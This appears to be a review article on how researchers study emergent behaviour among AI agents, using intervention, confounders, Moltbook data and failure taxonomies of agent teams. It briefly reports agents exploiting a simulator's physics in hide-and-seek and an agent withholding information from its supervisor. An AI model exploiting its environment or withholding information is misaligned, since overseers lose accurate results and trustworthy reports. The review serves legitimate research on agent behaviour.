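# Observation and controlled intervention in the study of emergent behaviour among AI agents

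## What is the difference between watching a group of AI agents and experimenting on it?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. When several agents share a game or a market, the group can show patterns that nobody built into any one of them, such as a common vocabulary, a division of labour or prices that rise together. Researchers study these patterns, called emergent behaviour, in two ways. In observational discovery, they look for structure in records of what the agents did, without changing the agents. In an intervention, they set a variable to a chosen value, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and measure what follows. This can show that changing one variable has no effect on another, even when the two are strongly linked in the records.

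### The agents and their patterns

Much of the research concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action. Training starts from roughly random behaviour and adjusts the network to make actions that earned reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies learn in the same game at once, so each agent's surroundings include other agents that are also changing.

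Newer work concerns agents that run on a language model. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps a loop of reasoning, acting and observing going without a person's help. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) contrast these agents with game-playing agents, which begin with almost no knowledge and change their weights as they interact. Language-model agents start with extensive knowledge of social behaviour from their training text. Their weights stay fixed while they interact, so they adapt only through the text that accumulates in their prompts.

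In a cooking game studied in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), pairs of trained agents developed roles that the game did not assign, a simple example of emergence. The two agents carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup as quickly as they can. Either agent could do the whole job alone, because the kitchen has ingredients, bowls and pots on both sides. In one pair, one agent fetched tomatoes along the bottom of the kitchen while its partner stayed at the top, carrying dishes to and from the pot and delivering the soup. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side.

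For language models, the standard example is a naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't, with no reward for agreement across the group. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and described a game with one partner, without mentioning a larger group. At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became dominant, and with three of the four models tested, the whole group was using it by about round 15. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced of the four, took longer.

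Researchers differ on how strictly they use "emergent". *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reserves it for global coordination that arises from purely local interactions, with no central institution, but accepts that others apply it even where an experimenter rewards the whole group for agreeing. For both the kitchen and the naming game, emergent behaviour can be defined as a pattern in a group of agents that no single agent's instructions or reward specifies.

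### Seeing and setting

The difference between watching and intervening can be stated exactly as a difference between two probabilities. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happened, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X happen. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) applies it to AI agents. The paper describes a system as a list of equations, one per variable, in which each variable depends on its causes and on some element of chance. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

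Two pricing agents, A and B, show how far apart the two probabilities can be. Both read the same demand signal, which is high half the time. Each agent independently raises its price with probability 0.9 when demand is high and 0.1 when demand is low. Neither sees the other's price. Over 1,000 rounds the expected counts are:

| Demand | Both raise | Only A raises | Only B raises | Neither raises |
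|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (500 rounds) | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Low (500 rounds) | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

A raises its price in 500 rounds, and B also raises its price in 410 of them (82%). In the 500 rounds where A holds its price, B raises in only 90 (18%). Anyone who sees this gap of 64 percentage points in the price log may well suspect that B follows A.

Now force A to raise in every round. Demand is still high half the time and B still responds to demand alone, so B raises in 450 of the high-demand rounds and 50 of the low-demand ones, which makes 50%. Forcing A to hold its price gives 50% as well. The causal effect is zero. The two calculations differ only in how they weight high and low demand:

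P(B raises | A raises) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(B raises | do(A raises)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

In the upper line the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 because a raise by A is a sign of high demand: 450 of A's 500 raises fall in high-demand rounds. In the lower line A's raise is unrelated to demand, since the researcher caused it. Demand is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together though neither affects the other. If demand had been logged, a researcher could have reached the right answer without intervening, because in high-demand rounds B raises 90% of the time whether or not A does. This method works only if the log includes every common cause that matters.

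If the log doesn't record demand, no amount of data can show whether A's price affects B's. A second market could produce the same frequencies in the price log even though B has no information about demand. In this market, A raises its price half the time, and B sees A's new price and copies the move in 82% of rounds. Here, unlike in the first market, forcing A to raise its price lifts B's rate of raising from 18% to 82%, a difference that would matter to a competition authority.

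### Where the approach comes from

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature*, called for a new field that would study machines empirically, as a class of actors with their own patterns of behaviour, much as ethologists study animals. Its list of open questions already included whether competitors' algorithms collude to fix prices. Rahwan and colleagues observed that the people studying AI systems were mostly the engineers who built them, who measured performance on benchmarks and rarely had training in experimental method or in causal inference from observational data.

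The review borrowed the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function keeps it in existence, and how it evolved. Researchers could ask each question about a single machine, a collective of machines, or a mixed group of machines and people. Randomised experiments and observational inference were both to be central to this research. The review also pointed out that researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can take apart and modify an AI system far more thoroughly than most living things.

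*Machine behaviour* set a research agenda but did not give a working procedure. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one in 2021. An analyst places a trained agent in a simulator, where the analyst can rewind a run, change one element and run it again from that point. The analyst then writes down a causal model, estimates its probabilities from many runs and uses it to answer three kinds of query. Association queries ask which things tend to occur together. Intervention queries, written with the do-operator, ask what happens when the analyst sets a variable to a chosen value. Counterfactual queries ask what would have happened in a case already observed if some part of it had been different.

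One of their six demonstrations resembles the pricing problem but involves a single agent. The agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to collect a reward pill. In its training mazes, the pill's side always matched the type of floor, grass or sand. The agent looks nearly faultless in such mazes, going left with probability 0.996 when the pill is on the left. When the analyst places the pill on the left regardless of the floor, that probability drops to 0.536, close to chance, because the agent had learned to follow the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and side, goes left with probability 0.996 in both cases, so an analyst who only watched the two agents in the original mazes could not have told them apart.

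Another demonstration involves two agents, one red and one blue, that step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other imitates it, with a random move 10% of the time. Their joint behaviour is the same whichever agent leads, so observation alone leaves the probability that blue is the leader at 0.5. The analyst then pushes the red agent to the left. If blue goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises to 0.823, because an imitator would seldom have gone right. If blue goes left, it falls to 0.361. A single push doesn't settle which agent leads, but the analyst can repeat it.

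Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their toy worlds hide some of the difficulty. In the maze, it is easy to see that the floor is a likely cause of the agent's behaviour. In a richer setting, the intervention may reveal that something other than the pill drives the agent, but finding out what takes much longer. A person has to come up with the hypotheses, and the work is slow.

### A common cause inside the agents

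Groups of language-model agents add another confounder because the agents are often copies of one model and share whatever habits it learned in training. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the full alphabet, the groups consistently settled on the letter A. Individual agents had overwhelmingly preferred A on their first move, before they had any history of interaction. In a log of the final rounds, the choice of A would look like a convention that the group had negotiated. The main experiment used a ten-letter list that excluded A.

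Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that research on naming games is probably in the training data, so the agents may be reproducing published results. They gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many also predicted that play would converge. Van Duijn and colleagues also find it hard, across simulations of this type, to separate behaviour that arises between agents from behaviour the models retrieve from pretraining.

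Flint Ashery and colleagues defend their work by pointing to an intervention. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers planted a minority of agents that always gave a different one. When the minority was large enough, the rest of the group adopted its name. Agents replaying a script with a fixed ending would have kept the original name.

This answers part of the objection. The agents' choices do depend on what their partners play, so the agreement is more than one habit copied 24 times. The experiment cannot show where the rule for responding to partners came from, and Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that a model might have learned from its training data that sticking with a successful name is sensible. They don't see this as a problem, because a rule for dealing with one partner does not by itself bring a whole group to agreement, and the group would stay divided if every pair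 kept its first successful name.

### What a researcher can set

A researcher can change a condition of the whole group by planting a minority of agents or by altering the payoffs, the number of agents or their options. In the naming game, groups of up to 200 agents still reached consensus, as did groups choosing from 26 names. A researcher needs many separate runs, or worlds, to compare such conditions because agents within a run affect one another's outcomes.

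An experimenter can also intervene inside one agent by setting the value of a concept, which is a feature of the situation that people can name, such as a teammate's position. This requires a suitable design, such as the concept bottleneck policies used by the cooking agents in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. Each agent first estimates a list of named concepts from what it observes, then chooses its action from those estimates alone. The experimenter can overwrite an estimate, in the simplest case with zero, and compare the reward before and after. Overwriting everything the agents estimated about their teammates ruined the performance of the pair that had divided the labour, but did not reduce the reward of the pair that cooked on separate sides.

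Where agents communicate, researchers can also experiment on their messages. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a paper on languages that agents develop among themselves, lists several ways to test whether a signal matters, including corrupting it, silencing it and removing the channel.

Finally, a researcher can edit an agent's written reasoning or the numerical states of its network while it works. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares the two in a small grid world. Edits to the reasoning text strongly redirected the agents' preferences among actions. Edits to a hidden representation had much less effect, even though that representation predicted how decisive the agent would be. As with the pricing agents, but here within a single network, a correlation in the records was a poor guide to what an intervention would do.

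### Controllability and fidelity

All these interventions trade controllability against fidelity. Controllability is how precisely a researcher can set one factor while holding the others fixed. Fidelity is how closely the system under study behaves like the baseline system, the unaltered group the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Small, artificial set-ups give more control. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a bare letter game over a realistic simulation to make the results easier to interpret, and *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* says that minimal environments make causes clearer, while warning that richer ones give prior knowledge more ways to leak in unnoticed. But a finding about 24 agents naming letters may not carry over to agents that negotiate contracts, and a finding about agents with a concept bottleneck may not hold for agents without one. Experiments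 on systems already in use avoid the artificial setting, but Rahwan and colleagues caution that the intervention may itself change how the whole system behaves, possibly harming its ordinary users. Records of an undisturbed group keep full fidelity but give the researcher no control.

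## What can be discovered by watching without changing anything?

Records of an undisturbed group of agents can reveal behaviour that nobody expected, at the scale and in the setting where it occurs, whereas an experiment can test only factors that somebody has thought of changing. When OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, for example, researchers who looked through the recordings found that some had learned to exploit the simulator's physics engine.

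The main obstacle is the volume of data. A training project can produce tens of thousands of recorded games, and the transcript of one task by a team of language-model agents can run to 15,000 lines. Researchers need ways to summarise these records without leaving out the behaviour they hope to find.

### Similar rewards, different behaviour

Researchers usually summarise a training run by the reward the agents earned, which can hide a lot about how they behaved. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Beyond Rewards* with a game in which three agents start at the centre of a flat area and earn reward by moving to any of three equally distant hills. They trained a team from scratch 50 times. Two of the runs, Trials A and B, ended with similar total rewards, but the agents behaved quite differently.

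To find such differences automatically, the researchers built a method named MOHBA. It needs only trajectories, the recorded sequences of states and actions, and makes no use of rewards or of the agents' networks. For each trajectory it learns a joint code z, a short list of numbers that describes what the team did together, and an individual code zᵢ for each agent i. Training works as follows:

1. One encoder network reads the whole trajectory and produces the joint code. Another produces the individual codes.
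2. A decoder network receives the current state and one agent's individual code, and predicts that agent's action. To predict well, it needs codes that capture how one way of playing differs from another.
3. A further network guesses each individual code from the joint code alone. A penalty for wrong guesses ties the two levels together.
4. A second penalty pulls the joint codes towards a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, so that similar trajectories gather in clusters.

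The training process maximises a single quantity:

J = E[ Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) ] − β · E[ Σ KL( q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z) ) ] − β · E[ KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ) ]

Here τ is a trajectory, π is the decoder's prediction of action aᵢ in state s, and q is an encoder's output. KL measures the gap between two probability distributions. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The other two are the penalties in steps 3 and 4, and β sets their weight.

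The researchers applied this to 25,000 trajectories saved at regular intervals during the 50 runs. Trials A and B were in different parts of the joint space. The individual codes showed that agents 0 and 2 behaved differently in the two trials, while agent 1 behaved the same way in both.

In a second game, two agents earn a reward if both enter region A or if they take one region each, but nothing if both enter region B. Each agent learned to go to A in some training runs and B in others, which would allow four combinations. The joint codes formed only three clusters, matching the three rewarded combinations. Describing each agent's habits separately would not have shown that the fourth combination was missing.

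Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared the method with a version that had no individual codes. The full method predicted actions much better, with an error of 1.3 against 6.9, but its clusters were about as tight as the other version's. Finally, the researchers mixed 400 recordings from four stages of OpenAI's hide-and-seek training, which people had already labelled with descriptions such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". The method's clusters corresponded well to these labels, which it had not been given. This is good evidence that the method can recover known behaviours, but weaker evidence that it can identify unknown ones, because a person still has to look at each cluster and decide what it means.

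*Beyond Rewards* was written when most multi-agent research studied agents trained to play games, and its encoders had to learn each game from scratch. The records of language-model agents are mostly text, so researchers can use existing embedding models, which turn passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Recent studies have used these embeddings to group social-media posts and descriptions of errors, and others have searched for interpretable features in training runs of the board game Diplomacy.

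### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is a site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026. People set up the agents and mostly watch. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, collected over 40 days from more than 120,000 agents. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) uses a later collection of 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, which covers the site up to the end of July.

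Researchers observed some behaviour on Moltbook that would have been hard to plan an experiment around. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which studied 27,269 agents over nine days, reports that they developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) examined the first three and a half days and found that about 9% of messages contained "my human", the agents' term for the person who runs them.

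It is easier to measure whether the agents hold conversations. The table shows the main results from Zerhoudi and colleagues beside the human figures they cite. The Reddit figure for thread depth comes from *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Reply links that run both ways | 3.3% | 30–60% on Reddit; 22% of follow links on Twitter |
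| Commented threads where no comment gets a reply | 85.6% | The median Reddit thread is three levels deep |
| Commented threads where the post's author takes part | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Posts without any comment | 59.6% | No figure given |

To measure reciprocity, the researchers drew an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first had replied to the second. Of the 1,151,825 arrows, 37,710 (3.3%) connected the 18,855 pairs in which each agent had replied to the other. The Twitter figure is a poor comparison because it measures follows rather than replies.

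The result also depends on the period studied. Holtz, using the same calculation, found reciprocity of 19.7% in the site's first days, while *Agents in the Wild* reports 4.1% over nine days. All three figures are below the human range, but the sixfold difference between studies of the same site is a reason not to treat 3.3% as a fixed property of AI agents.

The figure for flat threads is probably somewhat too high, because Moltbook's interface did not deliver every nested comment to the crawler, and Zerhoudi and colleagues collected complete threads for only 7,243 heavily commented posts. But other datasets also show flat threads. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, and Brach and colleagues describe threads on the site as even flatter than Reddit's, where roughly 60% of comments reply directly to the post.

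The share of posts with no comments changed the most. It was 5.4% in the first days, compared with 59.6% over 40 days. Many of the later posts were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, not attempts at conversation. These messages made up 64.1% of posts in the site's largest community, which held 63.4% of all posts, so they accounted for about two-fifths of posts on the site.

Researchers who want to study conversation have to filter out other material, and their filtering rules affect the results. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) began with 2.1 million posts and dropped 449,161 of them. It excluded five token-minting communities and any other community with fewer than one comment per 20 posts. This is reasonable for a study of how agents talk about one another, but it would make a count of unanswered posts too low, because it removes communities where almost all posts go unanswered.

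Di Ciocco and colleagues made a fairer comparison with people by matching Moltbook's first six months with January to July 2008 on Reddit, the first six months in which Reddit users could create their own communities. They counted how often comments connected three users in each of the 13 possible patterns. The pattern in which a user comments on two others, who neither reply nor interact with each other, was more common on Moltbook. Nearly all the other patterns, including those with replies in both directions, were more common on Reddit. This supports the finding of low reciprocity without relying on figures from unrelated studies, although the two sites still differ in era and technology.

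These counts do not show who decided to post. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that public records cannot separate an agent's own decisions from its user's prompting. Brach and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, a sign that people often triggered the posts. An outage, changes to the site's instruction files and a dispute over social feedback are also relevant to why the agents behaved as they did, but the descriptive figures alone cannot explain that behaviour.

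### Building a list of failures from transcripts

Teams of language-model agents that write software or solve problems leave detailed transcripts, called traces. Researchers can read many traces to build a failure taxonomy, an organised list of the ways teams go wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) developed the best-known example, MAST, from 150 traces of five systems.

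Six experts read these traces using grounded theory, a social science method in which categories are drawn from the material instead of a list prepared in advance. Each expert described the problems in a trace, compared them with earlier cases, and wrote notes that gradually became definitions. They stopped when further reading produced no new kinds of failure, after each had worked for more than 20 hours.

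In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor never asked, and the team repeatedly failed to log in. MAST classes the first agent's omission as "information withholding", one of 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues caution that similar behaviour can have different causes. An agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, because it ignored a message, or because the system lost part of the conversation.

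The next step was to test whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Three annotators independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and repeated this twice with new traces. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failures are absent from most traces, so two annotators who rarely mark anything will usually agree. To label traces on a large scale, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some examples, without training a new model. It matched the human experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77, which means chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

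The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on the same traces that had supplied the categories, after spending about ten hours resolving disagreements. Kappa was 0.79 in a round on two systems not used to build the taxonomy, which is a better guide to how well the definitions apply to other systems. The team then used the model to label 1,642 traces. The most common failure was repeating a completed step (15.7%), and withholding information was among the rarest (0.85%).

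Other studies report lower agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose a main problem for each trace from four categories based on MAST and reached a kappa of 0.62. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), annotators initially reached only 0.3 to 0.4, before they clarified their definitions. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how much discussion the annotators had beforehand.

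A taxonomy also reflects the systems its makers studied. MAST came from agent teams with a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that each keep a private context, and found that three of MAST's 14 failure modes do not arise there and some new ones appear.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, automated more of the process. They collected 3,211 debates in which several agents discussed a question over more than one round and still got it wrong. A language model summarised each debate and proposed short descriptions of what had gone wrong. The researchers sorted these descriptions under six broad headings, used text embeddings to cluster those that didn't fit, and had another model suggest new categories for the clusters. People removed overlapping labels.

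To check the result, three annotators each read the same 200 failed debates and described the errors in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. Its detailed labels covered 93.4% of the errors they described. This step guards against a common weakness of agreement scores, which can be high even when all the annotators overlook errors missing from their shared list. When the annotators used the taxonomy, their sets of labels overlapped by 82% for broad categories and 73% for detailed ones.

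Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, using a model that was not told the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, where a group keeps a mistaken view of the question, appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. Failure to recover from an error appeared in 37% of successes and 94% of failures, but this contrast is less informative because a group that makes an error and ends with the wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

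Comparing failed traces with successful ones is important because an error that is common in failures may be just as common in successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents. For one model, it found repeated steps, the most common failure mode in the original MAST data, in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

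Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, reused 1,048 of the MAST traces in a set of 1,828 and looked for small errors that did not decide the outcome. These occurred in 54.3% of successful traces and 75.2% of failed ones. Two people audited a language model's labels for 45 of the traces. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors they reviewed, but between them they noted 21 more that the model had missed, so the true rates are probably higher. To learn whether a particular error made a team fail, a researcher would have to correct it and run the task again.

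### Checking that a pattern is real

A large record will contain striking patterns by chance, and researchers can rule many of them out before asking about causes, for example by testing them on data they have set aside. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the joint code alone, how far apart the three agents ended up. They divided the distances into five equal-sized groups and tested the network on the 20% of trajectories held out from its training. It chose the right group 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Such a test is strictest when the reserved recordings come from separate training runs, because neighbouring recordings from one run tend to be alike.

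Reserved data lose some of their value if researchers revise the pattern each time they check it against those data. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), four language models label five reserved traces with a draft taxonomy. If their agreement (kappa) is below 0.75 or the labels cover too few of the errors, the program edits the taxonomy and tries again, for up to five rounds. With so few traces in each round, one easy batch could end the process early. The four models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

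Another check is to estimate how strong the pattern would look by chance. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared many users, then measured how similar their topics were on a scale where 1 means identical. Moltbook's groups scored 0.426 on average. To interpret that score, the researchers kept the groups as they were, shuffled the topics among the communities at random and repeated the measurement 1,000 times. The shuffled average was 0.347, so topics within the groups were only slightly more similar than chance would produce. On Reddit the real score was 0.609 and the shuffled one 0.344.

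The choice of baseline needs care. Zerhoudi and colleagues pooled the gaps between actions for the 100 most active agents and compared them with the pattern expected from agents acting at random moments. They took the very poor fit as a sign of scripts running in batches. But pooling agents that post at different rates would produce a poor fit even if each acted at random. Their finding that 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second is better evidence.

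Unequal amounts of data can also create an apparent difference between communities. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tested whether shifts in a word's meaning continue in the same direction from one period to the next. On one measure, the human score was 0.622 and Moltbook's was 0.167, but Moltbook's record allowed only seven comparisons between periods. When the researchers cut the record of PTT, a human forum, to the same length, its average score fell to 0.039. They based their conclusion on other evidence.

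Readers also need to know how many patterns a researcher examined. Among 600 communities there are 179,700 possible pairs. If a researcher tests each pair for shared users and accepts results that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 9,000 pairs will appear linked even if none are. Di Ciocco and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair. The correction is harder when the search is informal. Holtz had an AI assistant read samples of messages and suggest distinctive phrases and themes. There was no count of those the assistant passed over, so Holtz calls the themes exploratory.

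A search that covers too few traces can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one trace in 100 has a 22% chance of being absent from a random sample of 150 traces, and a 64% chance of being absent from a sample of 45. When experts stop finding new categories of failure, they have probably seen the common ones, but they may have missed rare ones.

Finally, a large number of records can come from a single independent case. The hill-climbing study had 50 separate worlds, so comparing them showed which behaviours recurred and which appeared in a single run. Moltbook is one world whose agents read and copy one another, and Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates. Millions of posts can describe that world precisely, but they cannot show whether a second Moltbook, started with the same agents, would develop the same habits.

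## When can records of what agents did show why they did it?

Records can show why agents acted as they did if something outside the group changed one condition for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour, and similar agents were not exposed to the change. Few records meet these requirements. When one agent seems to affect another, there is usually another possible explanation. Both may be responding to the same thing, they may have been alike from the start, or a person may be steering them.

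### Teamwork among agents that ignore each other

In a chase game in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, "greedy" pursuers showed signs of coordination even though each headed straight for the evader and ignored its teammates. The game has three pursuers and one evader on a square field whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the left reappears on the right.

The thesis measures coordination by how much one pursuer's action helps to predict another's action one step later. This quantity is called mutual information:

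I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) = Σ P(aᵢ, aⱼ) log₂ [ P(aᵢ, aⱼ) / ( P(aᵢ) P(aⱼ) ) ]

The score is zero when the first action does not help predict the second. Greedy pursuers should have had a flat score, like pursuers that move at random, but their score rose slightly as they became slower relative to the evader. The thesis calls this artefact "phantom coordination".

The appendix bases its explanation on replayed chases in which the pursuers moved at 0.4 times the evader's speed, too slowly to capture it. For 60 steps the pursuers formed a triangle. One approached from above and one from below, while the third kept switching between left and right as the shorter route across the joined edges changed. The evader zigzagged in the middle until a gap opened. The thesis attributes the score to averaging stretches like this one with the rest of the chase.

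This describes where the effect occurs but not what ties the pursuers' moves together. The likely link is the evader, which picks the heading θ that minimises

U(θ) = Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is its direction. Under this rule the evader runs for the widest gap and gives more weight to nearby pursuers, so it reacts to all three. Each greedy pursuer then reacts to the evader, whose position is a common cause of their moves, as demand was for the two pricing agents described earlier. Applied to the moves of those agents in the same round, the formula gives 0.32 bits, although neither affects the other. Among high-demand rounds alone it gives zero.

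The evader can also carry effects from one pursuer to another. If a researcher pushed one pursuer aside, the evader would change course and the other two would turn after it. The push would affect them even if they were ignoring the pursuer that was pushed. To find out whether pursuers respond directly to one another, the researcher has to fix the evader's path or hide the pursuers from one another.

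In one of the trained teams in the thesis, the pursuers could not see each other. That team's coordination score was no better than those of the other comparison teams, none of which averaged more than 0.15 bits per step, while a team trained with a full view reached 0.375. It also failed to catch the evader when the pursuers moved at 0.8 times the evader's speed or slower, whereas the team with a full view still succeeded at 0.5 times. The captures are better evidence that pursuers used each other's positions, because the coordination score includes whatever the shared evader contributes, and that contribution may differ between teams.

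### Influence or resemblance

Agents that interact are often alike before they meet, because they run on the same model, have similar personas or belong to the same community. Their later posts will then be alike too, even if neither agent influences the other. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that researchers generally cannot distinguish this similarity from influence in records of human networks when the records omit the traits that draw people together.

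Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, from 27 January to 28 February. They describe conflict as contagious. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% when it was not.

A thread's topic could produce the same numbers by making both the post and the replies hostile. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 35.6% of political items on Moltbook as toxic but only 0.5% of technology items. Politics accounts for 0.3% of the site's content, so it can't explain the whole difference, but other topics may have the same effect. Comparing hostile and calm posts on one topic would reduce this problem.

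Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, came closer to separating the two explanations. Each time an agent commented on a post, they used text embeddings to measure how similar that post was to the agent's previous 20 posts and to its next 20, then subtracted the earlier similarity from the later one. An agent that had always written about the post's subject would score high both times, so the subtraction removes this existing similarity.

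Topics can also spread across the site within a day. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The results for the real and random posts were both centred near zero and largely overlapped.

This is good evidence that one comment has no lasting effect on what prolific agents write. It is weaker evidence about most agents, because an agent needs at least 40 posts to fill both windows and the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. It is also weaker evidence about brief effects, because an influence that lasted one or two posts would barely change an average of 20.

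### Do upvotes change what agents do?

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes, but Li and colleagues conclude that votes have a negligible effect on what agents write.

For 45,275 agents with positive karma, a running total of the approval an agent has received, Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the upvotes made the agent more active. The average share was about 60% among agents with the most karma and about 35% near the middle of the karma ranking.

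But a share above 50% doesn't require any change in activity. An agent that posts once a day for ten days has a share of 60% if its fourth post happens to do best. Many agents probably had their best post early, because few posts went unanswered in Moltbook's first days and most did later.

The low figures, and the fall from 60% to 35%, may also partly reflect how many posts the agents wrote. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its most popular, the expected share is (n − 1)/2n, which is 45% for ten posts and 33% for three. Posts per day before and after the popular post would be a better measure, especially if compared with the same figures for similar agents that never had a popular post.

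The second analysis covered 9,214 agents with a persona, a short description of who the agent is meant to be. Average similarity between an agent's posts and its persona fell from 0.345 before the agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents moved away from their personas. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the reward.

The paper's other results suggest that much of the agents' movement away from their personas would have happened regardless of votes. Among agents active for at least a week, similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, in a calculation that didn't take votes into account. These figures are running averages that include comments, so they can't simply be subtracted from the others. Automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 57.2% of all posts, and about six in ten of those messages appeared on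 a single day, 9 February. An agent that joined in would have moved away from its persona however many votes its earlier posts had received.

Li and colleagues built a comparison into their test. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. Then they asked whether the next ten posts moved closer to the best ones and further from the worst:

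net progress = change in distance from the worst − change in distance from the best

A positive result means the agent moved towards what had earned votes. The researchers then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and recalculated. Shuffling breaks only the link between votes and content, so any drift in the agent's writing remains. The real results were centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones.

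The test could still miss a modest effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of Moltbook posts received no upvotes, so in many groups of ten the "best" and "worst" posts would have differed very little, and in some they would have tied.

| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of posts written after the most upvoted one; similarity to persona | Movement towards well-received posts and away from poorly received ones |
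| Agents | 45,275 for the share; 9,214 for the persona | Those with at least 20 posts |
| Comparison | None | The same posts with shuffled scores |
| Result | Share of about 60%, falling to 35%; similarity down from 0.345 to 0.256 | Centred on zero |

Both sets of measurements can be right, because an agent could post more and drift from its persona without moving towards the subjects that earned votes. But the causal conclusions aren't equally well supported. Changes over time could account for everything that Feng and colleagues measured. The shuffled test is good evidence against a large effect on content, but it doesn't cover how often agents post.

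Another reason to doubt a large effect is that votes can influence an agent only if they reach its prompt. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist that agents downloaded from Moltbook had no step for checking replies to their own posts until about 1 March, after the data in *MoltNet* end. An owner who noticed a popular post could still have asked the agent for more like it, and in the records that would look like the agent responding to reward.

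### A trial with random upvotes

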